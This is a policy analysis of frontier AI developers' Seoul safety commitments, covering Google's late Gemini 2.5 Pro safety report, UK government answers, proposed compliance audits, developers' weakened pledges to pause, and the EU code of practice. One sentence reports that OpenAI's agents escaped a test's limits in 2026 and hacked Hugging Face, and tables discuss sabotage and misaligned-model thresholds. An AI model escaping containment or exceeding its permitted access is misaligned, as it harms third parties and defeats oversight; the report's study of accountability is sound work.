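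The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts assign the grades. It reports choosing them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they receive. One panel member leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, so the panel is not entirely separate from campaigning. But there is little sign that supporting the statement leads to a good grade. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader recorded as signing it, and Z.ai still received a D for information sharing.

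The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. Mistral AI can see that it received an F for safety frameworks, but not how each reviewer weighed the evidence. Google DeepMind can read SaferAI's reasons for a mark of 10%, compare them with its own framework and dispute the result.

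## The complaint against Google and the British government's answer

The independent graders could assess what Google had written in its framework, but not whether the company kept its promises. In the summer of 2025, after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. MPs had already asked ministers what they thought of Google's compliance. Britain had announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, but the public record contains no British government assessment of whether Google kept them.

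### A release without a safety report

Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The company said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card at the time.

On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the gap in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to AISI.

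Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to the technology site TechCrunch on 3 April. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and launched the production version.

Google published a first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to TIME magazine, it was eight pages long and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google concluded there that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI, none of the reports up to that point named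 the testers or disclosed whether a government had taken part.

If Google's evaluations were sound, the late documentation probably exposed nobody to a severe risk. But for almost five weeks the public had only the company's word for that, and a developer with worse results could have followed the same timetable.

### The charge and the wording

PauseAI's British branch published the parliamentarians' open letter on 29 August. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name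 the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that AISI received the model only after the release on 25 March.

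PauseAI based its charge on two of the eight Seoul paragraphs. It alleged a breach of the spirit of paragraph I, under which companies assess a model's risks before deploying it. This is the weaker part of the case, because paragraph I covers making an assessment, not publishing one, and Google says it tested the model before release. The paragraph asks companies to consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", but PauseAI's quotation leaves out the word "internal". To prove a breach, a reviewer would need evidence from Google's own records that it tested too little or too late. Larkmoor, the hypothetical signatory whose tests finished three weeks after its launch, could have issued much the same statement as Google, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart. Nothing published suggests that Google did what Larkmoor did.

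The news reports emphasised a different promise, to "publicly report" what a model can do. That phrase comes from the Seoul text's list of good practices. Neither the list nor paragraph VII, on public transparency, sets a deadline. Under a literal reading, a company that publishes its report a month late still keeps both promises. The 2023 White House pledges fit the complaint better, because Google agreed in them to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major new public releases. But those pledges did not set a publication date either.

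PauseAI had a stronger case under paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess their models. Google's first model card did not mention outside testing, and the update mentioned only "third-party external testers", which explains very little about how outsiders took part. For months Google did not answer reporters who asked whether a government had been involved. It could reply that paragraph VIII has no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. Google probably fell short of the paragraph until late August, when it gave a magazine most of the missing information, though not what AISI had tested or found.

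The "experimental" label is a weak defence for Google, because the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail. Google's argument would be more convincing for a trial with a few hundred users.

Other developers also had late or missing reports. OpenAI published its report on a tool called Deep Research 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as thin, and xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That is a reasonable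 way to choose a campaign target, but a reviewer would have had to apply the same test to every signatory, and Google might not have had the worst record.

### What ministers told Parliament in 2025

The matter had been raised in the House of Commons two months before the letter. On 24 June an MP asked in a written question whether Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Two more written questions followed on 2 July, one on what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other on what he was doing to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments.

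Feryal Clark, a junior minister in Kyle's department, answered all three. Her first reply, *Google* (Clark, 2025), came on 2 July. She wrote that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements", and that AISI was in discussions with all major developers about implementing their frameworks. She welcomed the priority that Google's "recently published framework" gave to the risk of deception by AI models, and Google's plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

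Five days later she used the same text to answer the question about an assessment, in a second reply titled *Google* (Clark, 2025). Her answer about all the signatories, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), repeats it without the references to Google. All three replies contain the same typing error, "discussions will all major developers".

Clark did not say whether the government had assessed Google's compliance, and she did not promise that it would. She praised the framework, but the question was about a particular release. The discussions she described may well have covered adherence, since "implementation" is a broad word, but she reported no conclusion from them. For the other signatories, she offered no step beyond expecting them to keep their word and talking to them.

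The government had some excuse for caution, since it was not Google's home government. But an official could have compared Google's model cards with paragraph VIII without any confidential details. AISI had also received the model sometime after 25 March. If AISI had it by July, the department could have told Parliament what reporters had been trying to learn from Google since April.

British policy had also changed. During the 2024 election campaign, Kyle said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A minister therefore had little to gain from publicly ruling against an American company, although no published document shows that this influenced Clark's answers.

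### The question returns in 2026

In April 2026 the government received a written question about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under this approach, the rules apply mainly where people use a system, such as in a hospital or a bank. Such rules can prevent many harms, but they do not cover most of the companies' Seoul commitments, which concern how developers test and secure their models before anyone uses them.

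Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked Narayan more directly in the Commons on 20 May whether he agreed that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Narayan listed existing regulation and new powers over chatbots, and said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". When the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, he mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy". He did not refer to the Seoul commitments or to any company's record of keeping them.

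In the same session, Narayan praised AISI as one of the few laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. "Engaged" could mean anything from a conversation to a full evaluation. A year earlier, according to Google, AISI had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

Pressure increased after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan, the new Minister for Artificial Intelligence. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering additional statutory requirements. She also asked how confident it was that developers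 tested their models robustly enough before deployment. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

A different minister replied that day. McDonald (2026), the science minister, dealt only with Onwurah's questions about the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, who had taken a job at Anthropic. He wrote that the AI minister would answer the questions on AI safety separately. No such answer appears in the public record.

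Narayan had made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, on 7 September, three days after Onwurah's letter. In it, Narayan (2026) described the summer's incidents and said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He announced new spending and promised to consider stronger cybersecurity protections, but did not address whether voluntary commitments were enough. He came closest to doing so on 23 September, when he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). This leaves more room for legislation than Clark's replies did, but Narayan did not assess how well the voluntary commitments have worked.

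Byrne's committee then took evidence in public on 13 October. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered questions on subjects including how they work with AISI, and AISI and senior officials appeared on the final panel (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The committee published its conclusions on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It called AISI's work invaluable but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that, while companies cooperate only by choice, the government cannot be sure of seeing new models before they launch or of hearing about incidents. Nor can it be sure that a company will act when officials assess a model differently from the company itself. It also listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models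 and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Both gaps appeared in the Gemini case, since AISI received the model late and nobody verified Google's claim to have kept its commitments.

LaCasse reported in December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Google had also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted them after a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

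### Private dialogue or public findings

The best argument for keeping AISI's discussions private is that AISI depends on the companies for access. No British law obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and most leading developers are based in the United States or China. A company that expected AISI to publish criticism might share less, or share later. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI's position as delicate because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on powerful AI while demands for regulation grow.

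Some of the information should also stay confidential, as paragraph VII allows. A detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network could help an attacker do the same. Confidentiality may also let engineers admit weaknesses more freely, as it may have done at AISI's closed San Francisco conference.

Because these discussions are private, Parliament and the public have nothing to examine. Clark's answer would have been the same whether AISI had found Google fully compliant, had privately complained or had never raised the subject. The answer also makes it impossible to compare companies, because AISI's discussions with careful and careless developers would both count as "ongoing". A company that ignores private advice faces no consequences from its customers or investors.

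Confidentiality has not reliably secured access either, since some developers were reportedly slow to allow the early testing they had promised at Bletchley. AISI already publishes a good deal, including measurements of how well frontier models carry out cyberattacks. When one of its own tests went wrong in 2026, it investigated and published the results. It could probably publish a few basic facts about companies without losing their trust.

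AISI could, for example, publish a list showing whether it received each major model before launch, after launch or not at all. The list would reveal no dangerous detail and would let anyone compare developers. Google eventually gave TIME this information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it evidently did not consider this too sensitive to publish. Some developers might resent the list, but one that had given AISI nothing would have no cooperation to withdraw. The list would still not show whether a company had followed its own framework, because checking that requires access to internal records.

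### Third-party compliance reviews

The third-party compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose are meant to provide that access. The researchers compare several kinds of reviewer and find that none has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms are experienced in compliance work and handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have never carried out a compliance review. The obvious solution is to combine them, for instance by having an accounting firm hire an evaluator as a subcontractor, although sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

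The proposal has three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems, such as monitoring tools and code |
| Method | Framework as written | Short list of specific controls | Full list of specific controls |
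| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay to certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay to certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would not have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reviewer would have seen little that journalists had not, and the public would have learned only that a review had happened. A reviewer at the next level could have read Google's internal test reports, asked staff when they had finished the tests and published an overall result. This is probably the least ambitious version that would have answered the parliamentarians, though if reviews were annual, the answer might still have come months after the release.

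Homewood and colleagues explain where the costs of a review would come from but do not estimate a price. Reviewers usually charge for their time, so a company whose records are scattered across many teams would pay more. Managers also have to negotiate the terms, staff have to be interviewed, and lawyers may have to check which documents can be shared outside the company. A company can save money by reviewing itself first and appointing one person to deal with the reviewer.

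Payment also creates a conflict of interest, because a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse if the reviewer sells the company other services. Apollo Research, one of the possible reviewers, was among the outside testers Google named for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it reviewed Google's compliance for that release, it would partly be checking a process it had taken part in. METR's position is also slightly awkward, because METR staff helped write the proposal. Employees could mislead even an honest reviewer by keeping quiet out of loyalty, fear of retaliation or concern that an admission could be used in court.

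These reviews could also have benefits. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. Staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. Competitors could benefit too, because some companies' frameworks let them consider rivals' conduct when deciding how much risk to accept. A credible report that a rival is following its framework would give those companies less reason to relax their own.

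By May 2025 Google had not joined Anthropic and G42 in committing to such a review, but its position on outside scrutiny has since changed. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models, similar to the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test models before deployment. If it had existed in March 2025, it could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release, but testing a model is different from checking whether its developer follows its own framework.

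In September 2026 Google and five other Seoul signatories, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to a White House plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called the plan "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

The plan had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that they would also aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The audits are part of a separate agreement, so an auditor could approve a company's new controls without reading its Seoul framework. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a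 company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had examined its test records.

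## How developers later rewrote their promises

An auditor has to check a company against the version of its safety framework in force, which the company can change. Since early 2025, developers have qualified or dropped the most demanding promise they made at Seoul. In paragraph IV, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The paragraph has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each added one to their frameworks.

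### Google DeepMind and Meta

A few days before the Paris deadline for the Seoul promise, Google DeepMind published an exception that made its precautions depend partly on other companies. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that these safeguards do much less for society if only some developers use them.

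Version 3.0, published that September, covered more risks, including manipulation and misalignment. In December 2025 METR still counted Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both development and deployment, though the count does not measure how firm those conditions are.

Meta made a plainer promise in its first framework, also from February 2025. It would stop development if a model reached the "critical" risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. That promise, which METR was still quoting in December 2025, has no exception for competitors. But Meta promised to protect models against hacking and theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could use "commercially practicable" to justify skipping almost any expensive precaution.

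### OpenAI's clause on competitors

When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in effect. Under that framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

OpenAI replaced these rules on 15 April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules are about as strict as the old ones, although "sufficiently" leaves more to the company's judgement than the old scores did.

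The larger change is a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI explained this as a response to shifts among frontier developers and attached four conditions. It would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and outsiders could verify only the public acknowledgement.

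OpenAI also narrowed the range of risks that can stop a release. In 2023 it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, so a model that was too good at manipulating people could not be deployed. Version 2 no longer tracks persuasion. It covers only harms that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe and that it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes.

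### Anthropic's earlier promise

Anthropic rewrote its promise more than any other developer, partly because it had promised the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

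Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May, still contained that commitment. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not met it, the company would pause training of any equally capable or stronger model. If temporary measures could not make a released model safe enough, Anthropic would withdraw it. In the worst security case, the company would delete the model's weights.

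A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed an exception. If a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Matching a less careful rival was therefore possible before 2026, but the general rule in version 2.2 was still to stop.

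Anthropic had also loosened narrower requirements before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded more kinds of insider threat from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that standard addressed. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

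### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to advance the industry recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

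The table compares the two versions at each threshold. The thresholds changed slightly, so the second column gives the nearest equivalent. SL4 is a security level defined by the research organisation RAND.

| What the model can do | Required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Recommended for the industry in 3.0 | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
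| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Help expert teams develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 | Not stated |
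| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in regular reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case | Security research, detailed logs of AI development, and tests of model behaviour | Security near SL4, controls on insiders, and a strong argument that models lack dangerous goals | Expects to lead the industry, without a guarantee |

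The second row shows the change most clearly. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected that a model able to help expert teams develop new weapons would need a higher level of protection, and promised to define that level before training or deploying such a model. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. Anthropic still thinks developers should do more, but it now lists the higher standard in the recommendations column.

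Anthropic kept several procedural promises and added others. It still has an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against, rather than "hard commitments". Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and its public version omits important information.

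A promise to delay development or deployment survives in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

In the first situation, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it will delay until its safeguards match its competitors'. Anthropic promises no delay in the case in between, which is probably the most likely, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It also promises no delay for a model that could help develop new biological weapons but could not greatly speed up AI research, even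 if Anthropic is far ahead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his AI newsletter, wrote that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back unsafe models "if someone else did it first". That is slightly too generous to version 3.0, because the biological weapons case does not depend on anyone else going first. But to avoid using competitors as an easy excuse, Anthropic now requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk others already impose.

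### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes on the day it published version 3.0, one of them scientific. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

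Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. It wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

The last reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It preferred to rewrite the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

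Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is strongest when several companies are close behind. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise for every threshold, since Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise for the thresholds where it expects to meet its own recommendations anyway.

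Anthropic rewrote its promise when keeping it, which had been fairly easy in 2023, was becoming hard. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it judged that the model had not crossed it. For the next threshold, dramatically faster AI research, version 2.2 required security that Anthropic had not yet defined.

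Anthropic's experience also suggests that the old promise worked for a time. The company says the promise led staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

### Later versions in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, from April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy does not cover. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a useful statement of intent, but every developer is free to pause. At Seoul, the companies had promised to pause if they could not control the risk.

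Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

In May, Anthropic's version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in two ways. A model used to reach it by "significantly" helping a capable team, but now it must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic also lowered the required harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. Whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach probably depends on the model.

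Version 3.4, from July, revised the threshold for automated research, which also decides when the two remaining promises to delay apply. Anthropic will not consider a model to have crossed this threshold merely because progress is much faster than it would have been without AI tools. A steady or slowing overall pace does not meet the threshold for acceleration. Anthropic could still decide that a model has crossed the automated research threshold if the model could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. METR's *Published company policies* lists no version later than 3.4.

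### The Future of Life Institute's finding

In the July 2026 edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines. Some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. The experts who grade the companies thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in comments the institute published that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

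The companies' own documents support the finding for Anthropic. They support it more weakly for OpenAI, which kept its rule to halt at the Critical level but added a way to relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind's pledge was conditional by February 2025. The case against Meta is the least clear, because the summary of the Index does not quote the words Meta changed. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta concerned other matters, such as measurable thresholds.

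None of the four appears to have responded publicly to the finding, though Anthropic had explained its change at length in February. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted a reply only from Mistral AI, which was not one of the four and objected that the Index penalises open models. The institute's campaigning is a good reason to check the finding against the frameworks themselves, and in Anthropic's case they support the criticism.

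### Do the changes break the Seoul text?

Under version 3.0, Anthropic could acknowledge that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and still go ahead, partly because competitors pose the same risk. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments does not allow for this. The defence of the change depends on the clause that lets companies' approaches "(as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" evolve, provided they explain the changes publicly.

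On a permissive reading, the words in brackets cover everything in the eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop. This would let a company replace that promise with another approach, as long as it still manages risk effectively and gives its reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both published reasons for their changes. Paragraph II also helps the companies' defence because it lets them choose the basis for their thresholds. A company could define an intolerable risk as one that adds significantly to the risk competitors already impose, so a very dangerous model might stay below the threshold.

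Read strictly, the clause lets companies change how they carry out the commitments but not drop one. It first cites the evolving state of the science, so new evidence could justify a better test or a different safeguard. Only one of Anthropic's three reasons, the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities, clearly fits the clause. But that difficulty supports more caution, and Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

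The strict reading is more convincing for the promise to stop. Otherwise a company could withdraw the promise the day before it applied, explain this in a blog post and still comply. People at the time also took the promise seriously. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the companies' commitments to halt. But the drafters did not exclude paragraph IV from the clause, so a company accused of a breach would have a respectable defence.

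If the strict reading is right, Anthropic's version 3.0 falls short on adequacy. OpenAI's framework is harder to judge, because OpenAI may relax its requirements only if it concludes that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind's February 2025 wording has much the same problem as Anthropic's, because it made adopting the protocols conditional. The sentence METR quoted from Meta satisfies paragraph IV on either reading.

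A weaker promise does not prove that a company has released a model it should have held back. Anthropic wrote in February and July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It has not formally withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy those commitments, but that sentence does not appear in version 3.0 or 3.4.

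### Why the promises changed

Competition is the best-documented explanation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all referred to other developers when they qualified their promises. But a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive delay could give the same reason. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. These endorsements are consistent with a real fear of stopping alone, but they require nothing of either company until such an agreement exists.

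Changes in American policy probably influenced Anthropic, which cited them. For the other companies, the evidence is mostly timing. Google DeepMind published its conditional wording about two weeks after the new administration took office in January 2025, which left little time to respond to the administration's policies. OpenAI added its clause in April, but the reasons it gave concerned the technology and competitors.

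New legal duties explain why developers publish more documents better than they explain why the promises became weaker. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for Californian and European requirements, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A law that makes a company follow its published framework could discourage ambitious promises, but no company has given this as a reason for weakening its own.

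None of the companies cited the lack of a government review as a reason for its changes. It may still have contributed, but published reasons and dates cannot show how much each cause mattered inside a company. Internal drafts or board minutes might show this, but they are not public. If officials in Paris had asked whether Google DeepMind's conditional wording met paragraph IV, OpenAI and Anthropic would at least have known the answer before they changed their own frameworks. But Anthropic accepted more outside scrutiny than most signatories and still made the most explicit change, so a critical finding might not have stopped it.

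A review could have helped more by giving companies reliable information about each other. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence of what they are doing, and it admits that it will often lack that information. Governments could supply some of that evidence if they checked whether every signatory followed its framework, rather than just counting the published frameworks. A review in New Delhi would have come too early to examine version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect three days after the summit closed. Officials would have read version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause.

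## Laws and reporting systems that took up the frameworks

Officials gained the power to check safety frameworks from legislatures, not from a summit. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws requiring some of the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks. The European and Californian rules already apply, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The G7 countries have added a question about thresholds to a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD. Britain still relies on voluntary dialogue with the companies.

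### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant to cover only the most capable models. The law presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Companies can show they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way.

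The part of the code on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, starts with a framework much like the one promised at Seoul. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it puts a covered model on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For the public, companies agree only to publish summarised versions "as necessary".

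The code's rules on thresholds are stricter than the Seoul text, under which companies could base a threshold on almost anything. For the main risks, the code requires a company to define measurable tiers based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

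A company that has signed the code "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Unlike the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. The company still chooses what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify its choice to a regulator.

The code also covers whether companies follow their frameworks, which outsiders could not check when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company itself assesses whether its framework suits the risks and whether it has followed the framework. It must record any failure to follow it and the reasons. The clause that gives the AI Office the framework does not mention this assessment, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

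For each covered model, the company also sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, with test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first.

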